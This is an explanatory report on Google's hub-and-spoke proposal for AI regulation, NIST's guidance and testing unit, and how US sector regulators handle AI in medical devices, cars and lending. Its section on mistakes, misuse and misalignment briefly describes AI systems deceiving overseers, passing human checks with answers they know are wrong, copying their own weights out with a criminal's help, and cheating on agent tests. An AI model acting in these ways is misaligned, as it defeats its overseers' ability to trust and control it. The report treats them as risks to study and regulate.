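# Google's hub-and-spoke model of AI regulation

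## What Google proposed in 2023

In 2023 Google asked the United States to regulate artificial intelligence through the agencies that already oversee particular industries, such as banking, medicine and transport, with one central technical body advising them. Google proposed that this body be the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal institute that writes technical standards and guidance. Google called this a hub-and-spoke approach, with the technical body as the hub and the sector regulators, which make and enforce the rules, as the spokes. It argued against creating a new agency for AI alone.

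In June 2026, Google's paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* added a proposal for a separate, industry-funded body under federal oversight for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. For applications built on less capable models, Google still prefers existing law, amended in places, to a new regime.

### The white paper of May 2023

Google set out the 2023 design in two documents about a month apart, the second of which contains more of it. Google published the first, the white paper *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, on 19 May 2023 and addressed it to governments in general. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, sorted its recommendations under opportunity, responsibility and security in the launch post, *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (2023). Most of the recommendations concern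 research money, job training, immigration, trade and international cooperation, and those on regulation take up about a page.

On that page Google asks governments to require agencies to publish detailed guidance on how their existing powers, for instance against discrimination or unsafe products, apply to AI. Sector regulators would update their oversight and enforcement to cover AI systems, and explain how companies can use international standards, such as the ISO 42001 series, to prove that a system complies. Agencies would also report regularly on "capacity gaps", meaning whatever makes it hard for companies to follow the rules or for regulators to supervise them. The design depends on the staff and skills of existing agencies, some of which Google evidently expected to fall short.

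High-risk systems would also need documentation of their purpose, known inappropriate uses and risks, and of how deployers and users should manage those risks. Independent experts would assess the risks, but they could be "internal or external", so a company might use its own employees. The company would disclose the results, except for trade secrets. Penalties would be proportionate, and offenders would get a reasonable chance to fix the problem.

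These recommendations do not use the phrase "hub-and-spoke" or suggest that NIST should advise the other regulators. The closest they come is a passing reference to "centers of government expertise" in the part on research funding. Google also allowed that some problems might need new organizations and institutions. Read on its own, the white paper is compatible with a new AI agency.

Google defined high-risk systems as those "intended for use in applications that pose a material risk" of serious harm to people or property, or of cutting people off from essential services. The definition depends on a system's intended use, not on what it could do in other hands. The same language model is high-risk when a hospital uses it to rank emergency patients but not when an app uses it to suggest recipes. A chatbot that could give expert help with a dangerous pathogen would fall outside the definition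 if its developer sold it for office work.

Although the white paper's test was intended use, its security section also recommended that governments "consider thresholds (e.g., size, capability)" above which AI systems may bring new risks and need additional oversight. Google named no threshold and no agency to apply one. In its 2026 paper, it proposed that a model count as frontier at first if its training took 10^26 floating-point operations, a measure of the total arithmetic involved. Google regards that number as a placeholder, both too broad and too narrow as a guide to risk. It wants to replace it with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help in creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tools that threaten the public. Google has thus added a capability test for frontier models to its 2023 test of intended use.

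The white paper recommends research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. It proposes no alignment rule, so developers would not have to demonstrate anything about a model's alignment before releasing it. It recommends that governments fund safety and alignment research together with the leading laboratories, support institutions where academics, companies and officials study safety jointly, and develop strategies for aligning complex systems with human values. There was a case for putting research before rules in 2023, because regulators had few reliable tests to write into a rule. That summer, Anthropic, another AI developer, argued that existing evaluations were an incomplete patchwork and that rules demanding interpretability (an understanding of a model's inner workings) were not yet feasible, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft,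 Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability*.

### The comment of June 2023

Google introduced the hub in its response to a public consultation that Anthropic also answered. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, opened the consultation in April. In its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), NTIA asked which voluntary or compulsory measures would give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, effective, ethical and safe. It received more than 1,440 comments, about 175 of them from organizations, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024). Google filed its 33-page comment on 12 June, the last day.

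In 2023, Google backed a central agency like NIST "informing sectoral regulators overseeing AI implementation" and rejected a "Department of AI". It argued that finance, health care and other regulated fields each raise their own problems, which regulators experienced in those fields would handle better. A new agency, it said, would write "upstream rules that are not adaptable to the diverse contexts" in which people use AI. The fullest quotation is in Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI’s calls for government A.I. czar*, a repost of a CNBC report.

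In AI regulation, "upstream" refers to developers, who design and train models, and "downstream" refers to deployers, who use them in products or services. One company can be both, and a deployer that trains a model further on its own data also becomes a developer. Preferring sector regulators to upstream rules means preferring to regulate AI at the point of use. Goodman reports good reasons on each side. Developers make the critical early decisions, know things about the model that nobody else knows, and may be best placed to manage certain risks. Deployers control the context, and many harms depend on context or appear only in use. Goodman concluded that both should be accountable.

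Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, also wanted existing agencies to regulate AI. She objected to an "FDA for AI" because it would treat AI as a separate thing. She wanted AI systems to pass some form of certification based on their purpose before use, and existing agencies to keep and assert their jurisdiction. OpenAI and Microsoft called for a new agency to license the most capable models. Google disagreed with them less than the phrase "Department of AI" suggests, since Walker told the Washington Post that he was "not opposed" to a regulator that licenses large language models, though he wanted the government to look at the technology more broadly. The Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* raised a different problem with Google's plan, which is that NIST has no authority to enforce rules.

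A year later, Walker (2024) restated the design for a wider audience in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*. The hub was now a center of technical expertise, at an agency like NIST, that would improve the government's understanding of AI and support the sector agencies. Walker compared AI to engines and electricity, which no single department governs, and urged the government to "make every agency an AI agency". He also said regulators should focus on what AI systems produce rather than on the fast-changing computer science behind them.

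### The design as a sequence

Google never described the procedure from start to finish, but its recommendations together form five steps. They would apply, for example, to a bank that wants an AI system to help it decide on mortgage applications.

1. The hub issues guidance. NIST might publish methods for testing such a system for errors. Google spelled this step out in June 2023. NIST would give other agencies technical guidance on managing the risks of AI, as OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* (2023) summarizes the plan.

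2. The sector regulator turns the guidance into requirements. A banking regulator would tell lenders which tests it expects of them. Google did ask regulators to update their regimes and explain how existing powers apply. That they would build on the hub's guidance is an inference. Google's word for the hub's role was "informing", and the white paper refers regulators to international standards.

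3. The deployer complies. The bank documents the system and obtains a risk assessment. Google spelled out these duties for high-risk systems but was less clear about who bears them. In the white paper the documentation has to include advice for "independent deployers", which sounds like a job for the developer. Torres, in *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI Respond to Biden's Call for AI Accountability*, describes the June comment as putting the duties on deployers, and the white paper's penalties are for "non-compliant deployments".

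4. The regulator enforces. Google asked for updated enforcement regimes and proportionate penalties. It did not specify who would impose the penalties. With no central enforcer in the design, that leaves the sector regulator, acting under whatever laws it already has.

5. Reports return to the hub. This step is mostly inference. Google wanted agencies to issue regular reports on capacity gaps, but it did not name the hub as their reader. Those reports would also cover missing staff and skills, not mortgages that the bank wrongly refused.

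NTIA's own recommendations would have made the fifth step more useful. Goodman proposed that an existing or new federal agency keep registries of high-risk AI deployments, harmful incidents and audits. If a banking regulator found a fault in a lender's system, a health regulator whose hospitals use the same underlying model could then learn of it from the registries, instead of perhaps having to discover it independently.

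### Mistakes, misuse and misalignment

How well this sequence can protect people depends on the kind of harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), written at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, rather than by its policy staff, offers a useful classification of AI risks by who or what is at fault. The paper is about harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, but its categories were designed to fit AI harms in general. It appeared in April 2025, two years after the policy, and does not cover governance, so the comparison with the 2023 design is this report's and not Google's.

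A mistake is a harm that an AI system causes unknowingly and that nobody intended. For example, an AI agent that runs a power grid might cause a blackout by overloading a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Google DeepMind (2025) called this category "accidents" when it announced the paper.

Misuse occurs when a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. The standard example is a hacker using a model to help attack critical infrastructure.

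Misalignment is harm from an AI system that knowingly acts against what its developer intended. For example, a system might give confident answers that pass human checks while it "knows" they are wrong. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly. Harm counts as misalignment if its cause lies in the model or its training, even when the model could not put that cause into words, and as a mistake if its cause lies in outside facts that nobody gave the system. Their example of a mistake is a normally funny joke about death, told to a user who is at a funeral when the system has no way to know that.

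If the bank's system turns down minority applicants more often because some part of the model responds to their protected status, Shah and colleagues class that as misalignment rather than a mistake. Yet discrimination is one of the harms that Google, in 2023, expected existing law to deal with. Misalignment also includes harms that regulators have not long policed as they have biased lending, such as a system deceiving its overseers to pursue its own long-term goal.

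The fourth category, structural risk, covers harms that arise from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems. Correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

Real cases can belong to more than one category. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's computers, which would also be misuse. Shah and colleagues argue that misalignment is a property of the model, so examining the model is in principle enough to find it, at least for specific inputs. Identifying mistakes and misuse requires knowing the setting in which people use the system. Sector regulators have experience and legal powers in those settings, while the model usually comes from a developer further upstream, where Google did not want a new agency making rules.

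## The central body: what NIST can and cannot do

NIST had begun doing part of the hub's job before Google proposed the hub. Congress told NIST in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, four months before Google's white paper. A sector regulator looking for technical guidance on AI would probably start with that framework.

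### The AI Risk Management Framework

The framework is meant for any organization that builds, buys or uses AI. NIST lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, such as safety, reliability, security, privacy and fairness, and divides the work of achieving them into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) breaks the functions into dozens of outcomes that companies may choose from.

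The Govern function covers the organization as a whole. A bank, for example, would decide how much risk it accepts, make its executives responsible for decisions about AI, train its staff and keep an inventory of its AI systems. It would also plan for failures in software or data it buys.

Under map, the bank looks at one system, such as the one that helps it decide on mortgages. It records the system's purpose, whom it affects, which laws apply and the limits of the system's knowledge. It also considers uses beyond the intended one, which Google's definition of high-risk systems left out. The bank should then know enough to decide whether to go ahead with the system.

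Measure means testing the system for errors, security holes, privacy problems and bias before release and regularly afterwards. People who did not build the system should take part, but they can be the bank's own employees, as in Google's white paper.

Under the manage function, the bank acts on the results. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, it judges whether the system does what it should and spends money and staff time on the largest risks first.

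The framework has no pass mark. Each company sets its own risk tolerance, then shows that the remaining risk is within it. Two banks could follow the framework faithfully while one wrongly refuses twice as many applicants as the other. A regulator that wants a limit on wrongful refusals has to set one itself.

In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, a supplement for models that produce text, images and other content. It describes 12 risks that these models create or make worse, including confident false statements, help with chemical or biological weapons, leaks of personal data, and third-party components that a deployer cannot trace. It suggests more than 200 actions to address these risks, emphasizing testing before release, labeling the origin of content and disclosing incidents.

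NIST is now revising the main framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The 2023 version recommends diverse teams and an assessment of environmental impact. Because NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, a new administration can change the hub's advice without asking Congress, so the advice regulators rely on may change after an election.

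### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

NIST's guidance becomes compulsory only when someone with legal power makes it so. Most examples of this come from computer security, where NIST has issued guidance for decades.

A regulator can write NIST guidance into its own rules. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) did this in 2010, when it first allowed doctors to prescribe controlled drugs electronically. Its rule requires identity checks on prescribers that meet a level set in a NIST guideline. This is the closest match to Google's design, since the technical body works out the method and the sector regulator enforces it. But a federal rule that incorporates a document covers only one edition of it. NIST has replaced its identity guideline several times since 2010, and a new edition binds prescribers only if the DEA amends the rule. AI guidance dates quickly, so regulators would have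 to amend their rules often.

The government can also set conditions as a buyer. Since the end of 2017, the Defense Department has required contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information to follow a NIST security standard. At first, contractors attested to their own compliance. The department's inspector general found in 2019 that they were not consistently complying, and in November 2025 the department began phasing in a certification program.

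The buyer's route is less developed for AI. NTIA's *Increase Federal Government Role* (2024) records a proposal for vendors of critical AI systems to attest that they follow the AI Risk Management Framework. Experience with defense contractors suggests that such attestations would need checking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST unit that tests advanced AI models, may do some of it. According to NIST, CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI for a federal platform called USAi.

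A legislature can make compliance with a framework a legal defense, as Texas did in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can escape liability if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. This gives companies a reason to follow the profile without obliging them to. But the reason is fairly weak, because the act mostly prohibits building or using AI with the intent to cause certain harms, and few companies expect to need a defense against that.

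Finally, a court can use published guidance as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done, but it does not have to follow that guidance. In the classic American case, *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most tugs had none. By the same logic, a judge could find a bank either careful or negligent, whether or not it had followed the framework. This route is also slow, because somebody has to be harmed and sue first.

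### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 was the closest the United States came to enacting Google's design. The order required NIST to write the supplement on generative AI, guidelines for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and benchmarks for testing dangerous abilities, especially in cyberattacks and biology. It also assigned work to the sector agencies. For example, the Treasury had to report on how banks should manage AI-related security risks, and the health department had to set up a program to track clinical errors involving AI.

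The order connected the hub to the spokes for critical infrastructure, such as power and water. The Department of Homeland Security had to build NIST's framework into safety guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, the White House was to coordinate steps by the responsible agencies to make suitable parts mandatory. The order only "encouraged" independent regulators, such as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the interstate power grid, to consider doing the same.

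The agencies delivered much of the advice on time. The Treasury published its report in March 2024, Homeland Security published its guidelines in April, and NIST released the Generative AI Profile in July, on the day it was due. But President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the agencies had turned the guidelines into compulsory rules.

The order went further than Google had proposed by requiring developers to report to the Commerce Department under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Google later adopted as its placeholder, had to disclose the training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked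 the order.

The AI Risk Management Framework survived the order's repeal because it predated the order and was based on a statute. The Generative AI Profile also survived, and Texas wrote it into law five months after the repeal. The government's new unit for testing models continued under another name. Using the two documents and working with the unit were voluntary for developers. The repeal ended the order's reporting requirement and its plan for compulsory guidelines.

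### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The testing unit began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up inside NIST in November 2023. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project. That November, the institute and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

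In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. It stayed within NIST, and NIST (2025) presented it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. CAISI later signed testing agreements with three more developers (Knowledge Hub Media, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*). The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

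The department created and renamed the unit without an act of Congress, so a future secretary could reorganize or close it. Representative Jay Obernolte has sponsored a bill to establish the unit in law, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

CAISI cannot make a developer hand over a model. Its own description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, refers to "voluntary agreements" with developers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, co-written by former NIST chief AI advisor Elham Tabassi, companies grant access at their discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. A developer can therefore have one model tested and withhold the next. If CAISI finds a serious fault, it can tell the developer but cannot order a fix or delay the release.

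NIST can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download them. Several of its published evaluations are of Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's in September 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, and GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. These evaluations can help an American hospital or bank that is considering a Chinese model. They are less useful to a bank's regulator if the bank has bought a closed model from an American company, as is likely.

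Even these publications have since stopped. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites reports that CAISI had to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and asks the White House to let it publish as much as possible. The assessment of GLM-5.2 still appeared after the first reports, but by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. Some work still reaches the public through partners. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

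CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. A Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

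The unit has meanwhile moved closer to the White House. In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

### Authority, information and capacity

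As a hub that only informs, NIST cannot make an unwilling agency act. If a banking regulator ignores its advice on testing mortgage systems, NIST cannot appeal or impose the tests itself. The Washington Examiner pointed out in 2023 that NIST would need new powers from Congress. Executive Order 14110 showed that a president can apply some of the pressure NIST cannot, but the order only encouraged independent regulators to act, and the pressure ended when the president left office.

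CAISI's move towards the White House could have a similar effect. Some expect it to bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money, as ABC News reports, while critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. That would be a serious loss for a hub of this kind, because regulators have no legal duty to follow NIST's advice and their main reason to do so is trust in its technical judgment.

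The hub also depends on information that others choose to give it. Developers decide which models CAISI sees, and the repeal of the 2023 order ended its requirement that they report on their training runs. Some of the government's test findings may not reach the regulators, and a regulator of power companies, for example, cannot base a rule on results it is not allowed to read. In June 2026 Trump gave the job of classified cyber testing to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and let the NSA's director decide when to share results with developers and researchers. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the administration finalized a separate set of voluntary cyber tests in August. A month later it had not released the framework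 for them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

CAISI's capacity is small by any published figure. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. NIST (2026) reports a budget of $11 million and plans to raise it to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million and considers that too small for CAISI's tasks. Obernolte thinks the unit needs close to $100 million. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed in January 2026 that it could use more resources, according to FedScoop (2026).

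Money would not solve all of this. The Council on Foreign Relations paper describes people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way as the scarcest resource, and notes that they increasingly work for private companies. Testing methods are also unsettled. Once models reach top scores on a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them, and a certificate may no longer apply if the system changes after it is issued. CAISI has also written about models that cheat on tests of AI agents.

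CAISI is also probably not the hub that Google had in mind. Its list of partner agencies includes the departments of defense, energy and homeland security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies, but not the regulators of banks, medicines and cars. CAISI concentrates on threats to national security and competition with China, so the rest of NIST would do most of the work of advising sector regulators. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI in its 2026 budget, including CAISI's share.

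Companies may cooperate with NIST because it does not police them, which is a good reply to the complaint that it lacks enforcement power. A developer that fears a fine or a ban has a reason to hide its worst test results. Senator Budd's letter calls NIST's experts a trusted resource for leading developers, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This evidence is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it, since a company might equally support a weak tester in the hope of avoiding a strong regulator.

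Aviation offers better evidence. Since 1976, American pilots have reported their own mistakes and near misses to NASA instead of to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA waives some penalties for pilots who report unintentional violations. Pilots report to NASA partly because it cannot punish them, and partly because they want to avoid the FAA's penalties. Under the hub-and-spoke model, a bank would be in much the same position, with NIST to advise it and a banking regulator to punish it. The developer that sold the bank its AI system would not be in that position, because no federal agency licenses AI developers as the FAA licenses pilots.

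## Sector regulators and AI mistakes

Sector regulators, unlike NIST, can demand test results, order recalls and fine companies. They had these powers long before AI was used in medical scanners or cars, and they have dealt for decades with faults that resemble AI mistakes, such as a heart monitor that misses an irregular beat. The hub-and-spoke model should therefore be most likely to work here. But the agencies' rules differ a great deal, and several became looser in 2025 and 2026.

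### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI when it is part of a medical device. Under federal law, a device is roughly any non-drug product that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and software can qualify. The FDA uses the same definition for products that rely on generative AI, so it does not need a new law for each new kind of model.

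Makers need FDA authorization to sell most AI medical devices. They usually get it through 510(k) clearance, by showing that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. In July 2025, 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's list, or 96%, had been cleared this way, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The older product may have contained no AI, and most makers do not have to test the new one on patients. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025, recommends that makers describe the model, the data behind it and its performance in different groups of patients.

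AI software also changes more often than a scalpel or a hip implant. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a maker can get future changes approved in advance. The maker of a tumor detector might describe how it will retrain the software on images from newer scanners and which tests the new version must pass. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

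Once a device is on sale, its maker must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, usually within 30 days of learning about them. Hospitals also have reporting duties. The FDA can order a recall if a device is likely to cause serious harm or death, though makers nearly always recall the product themselves first.

The TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's sinuses, illustrates what these reports can and cannot reveal. In 2021, when the device had been on the market for about three years, its distributor, Acclarent, announced that the software would now use machine learning. The FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events since, according to a Reuters investigation (*As AI enters the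 operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Tuoi Tre News, 2026). At least 10 people were injured, most of them allegedly because the system showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Two patients who had strokes have sued.

The company that now owns TruDi says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. The reports cannot show whether it did, because they do not include how many operations surgeons performed with the system, and hospitals may have used it more after 2021. The FDA cautions that such reports often lack detail and cannot establish blame on their own. But they identify the product and its maker, and they give the agency a reason to investigate.

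Recalls are somewhat firmer evidence. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of authorization. That was about twice the rate for all devices authorized under similar rules, according to Reuters. Each recall means someone caught a fault, but so many early recalls suggest the checks before sale are too weak.

In January 2026, however, the FDA said it would ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health professional, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). It made the change without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for a revision of this size.

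None of the 1,614 AI-based devices on the FDA's list by September 2026 used generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA, the most experienced of the sector regulators, was still asking how to regulate such devices nearly four years after ChatGPT launched. Its August discussion paper (FDA, 2026) covers how to assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards, and proposes judging their risk by how independently a device acts and how much damage a wrong output would do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports that approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but wants the FDA to leave out software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. The FDA received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate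 generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

### Automated driving

Under a 1966 law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for cars, and manufacturers certify that their own cars comply. NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. Most of the standards concern physical equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. A robotaxi company whose cars meet them does not have to prove to NHTSA that its software drives well.

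NHTSA relies instead on crash reports. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving, or driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises. The requirement applies even if the system switched off before the impact, as long as it was in use within the previous 30 seconds.

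The agency relaxed the order in June 2025, keeping its basic structure but significantly easing some reporting duties, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. If a car with driver assistance has to be towed after a crash, they must report it only if someone died or went to the hospital, the car hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user, or an airbag deployed, as Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* explains. The consumer group objected that NHTSA needs more data on these systems. A car that steers into a barrier and hurts nobody may have the same fault as one that later kills someone.

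NHTSA publishes the reports with a list of their limitations. For instance, the reports do not include how many miles each company's cars have driven, so the company with the most crashes may just have the most cars on the road.

If NHTSA finds a safety defect, it can order a recall, and faulty software counts as a defect. It can also fine companies that do not report properly, as it did with Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. In November it recalled the software in all 950 of its cars, and in 2024 NHTSA fined it $1.5 million for the incomplete reports.

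The fine was trivial for General Motors, but Cruise had broken a legal duty by withholding what it knew. A developer that withholds a bad test result from CAISI breaks no such duty. The case also shows the weakness of a regulator that acts only after something goes wrong. California's motor vehicle department was able to suspend Cruise's permits two weeks before the recall because California, unlike NHTSA, requires a permit for driverless cars.

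### Credit models

Lending laws that were not written for AI already apply to it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, whether a loan officer or a model makes the decision. Regulation B, which implements the act, also requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give the specific main reasons, or to tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. If the bank in the mortgage example cannot explain why its AI system refused someone, it is already breaking the law.

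Mistakes are harder to find in lending than in cars or medical devices. Banks have no general duty to report a credit model's errors, and an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses has no other decisions to compare the refusal with. Regulators have data on mortgages, because most lenders must report the outcome of each application along with the applicant's race, sex and income. These data can show that a bank refuses one group unusually often, but not whether its model is the reason.

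Bank examiners can also inspect the models. From 2011 they used joint guidance on model risk, and banks and their suppliers came to rely on it heavily, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) still covers testing, validation, monitoring and products from outside suppliers. But the agencies say the new guidance is not enforceable and that they will not criticize a bank for ignoring it. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on how to examine credit scoring models.

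In Google's design, regulators turn technical advice into requirements, but the banking agencies have done the opposite, making advisory what banks had in practice treated as required.

The agencies also left generative AI and AI agents out of the guidance because both are new and changing fast. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out how to control AI agents themselves. The agencies promised to ask the public about these systems "in the near future", but in July that request was still only a plan, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

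The underlying laws still apply if the bank lets a language model judge mortgage applications. It must still give reasons for each refusal, and its regulators can still fine it or make it compensate applicants. But regulators have become less willing to pursue disparate-impact cases, in which a lending rule looks neutral but hurts one group more than others without a good business reason. Few credit models use race openly, so such a case is often the only way to challenge one. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give these cases low priority. The OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact that July, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed removing it from Regulation B.

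Some states have continued enforcement. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. Earnest's model used the average loan default rate among former students of the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that Earnest had never tested its models for such effects.

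### How many mistakes are too many

Google's best argument for sector regulators is that the acceptable error rate for AI depends on how it is used. In an invented example, an AI system screens 10,000 people for a cancer that 50 of them have. It detects 90% of the cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy people, so it finds 45 cancers, misses 5 and alarms 995 people who are well. Doctors may welcome the system if the next step is a second scan, but they would not use it if the next step is surgery. The same 10% miss rate would be unacceptable in a self-driving car detecting pedestrians.

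An AI system that misses five cancers does well if radiologists working alone would miss ten, and badly if they would miss two. NIST can help work out how to measure these error rates reliably, but a regulator deciding whether they are acceptable has to know how dangerous the disease is, what follows a positive result and how well doctors manage without the system. The FDA already has people who know this, while a new AI agency would have to hire such people or keep asking the FDA.

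Knowledge of the profession also helps a regulator investigate reports of mistakes. The FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors, which use AI to recognize abnormal rhythms, had missed a rhythm or a pause. Medtronic told Reuters that its monitors had missed only one, and that some of the other reports resulted from how the data were displayed. It had attributed some incidents to user confusion. To check such an explanation, an investigator needs to know how cardiologists use the monitors, which expertise in machine learning alone would not provide.

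### Chatbots that belong to no sector

The argument is much weaker for general-purpose chatbots. A person can ask the same chatbot about chest pain, an eviction notice and a pension, but its developer doesn't sell it as a medical device, an investment adviser or anything else that sector regulators oversee.

The FDA's authority over a product depends on its intended use, which the agency judges largely by the maker's claims and the product's design. A chatbot sold as a general assistant will usually fall outside that authority, even if many users ask it about their symptoms. Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* describes the FDA's January 2026 changes, which affect both chatbots and wearable devices, as a sign that the agency means to relax its restrictions on low-risk products. The position is similar in law and finance. States punish people who practice law without a license, and securities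 regulators register investment advisers, but legislators wrote those rules for people and firms whose business is selling advice.

In its 2023 white paper, Google asked governments to clarify who is liable when people misuse general-purpose systems. It did not say who should deal with mistakes these systems make, though its 2026 paper makes some recommendations on chatbots.

General consumer protection law fills part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

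The FTC used this power against DoNotPay, which advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the commission, the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. In a settlement that became final in February 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers. The case was fairly easy because DoNotPay had made a specific claim that the FTC could check. A developer that calls its chatbot a helpful assistant and warns that it can make mistakes promises much less.

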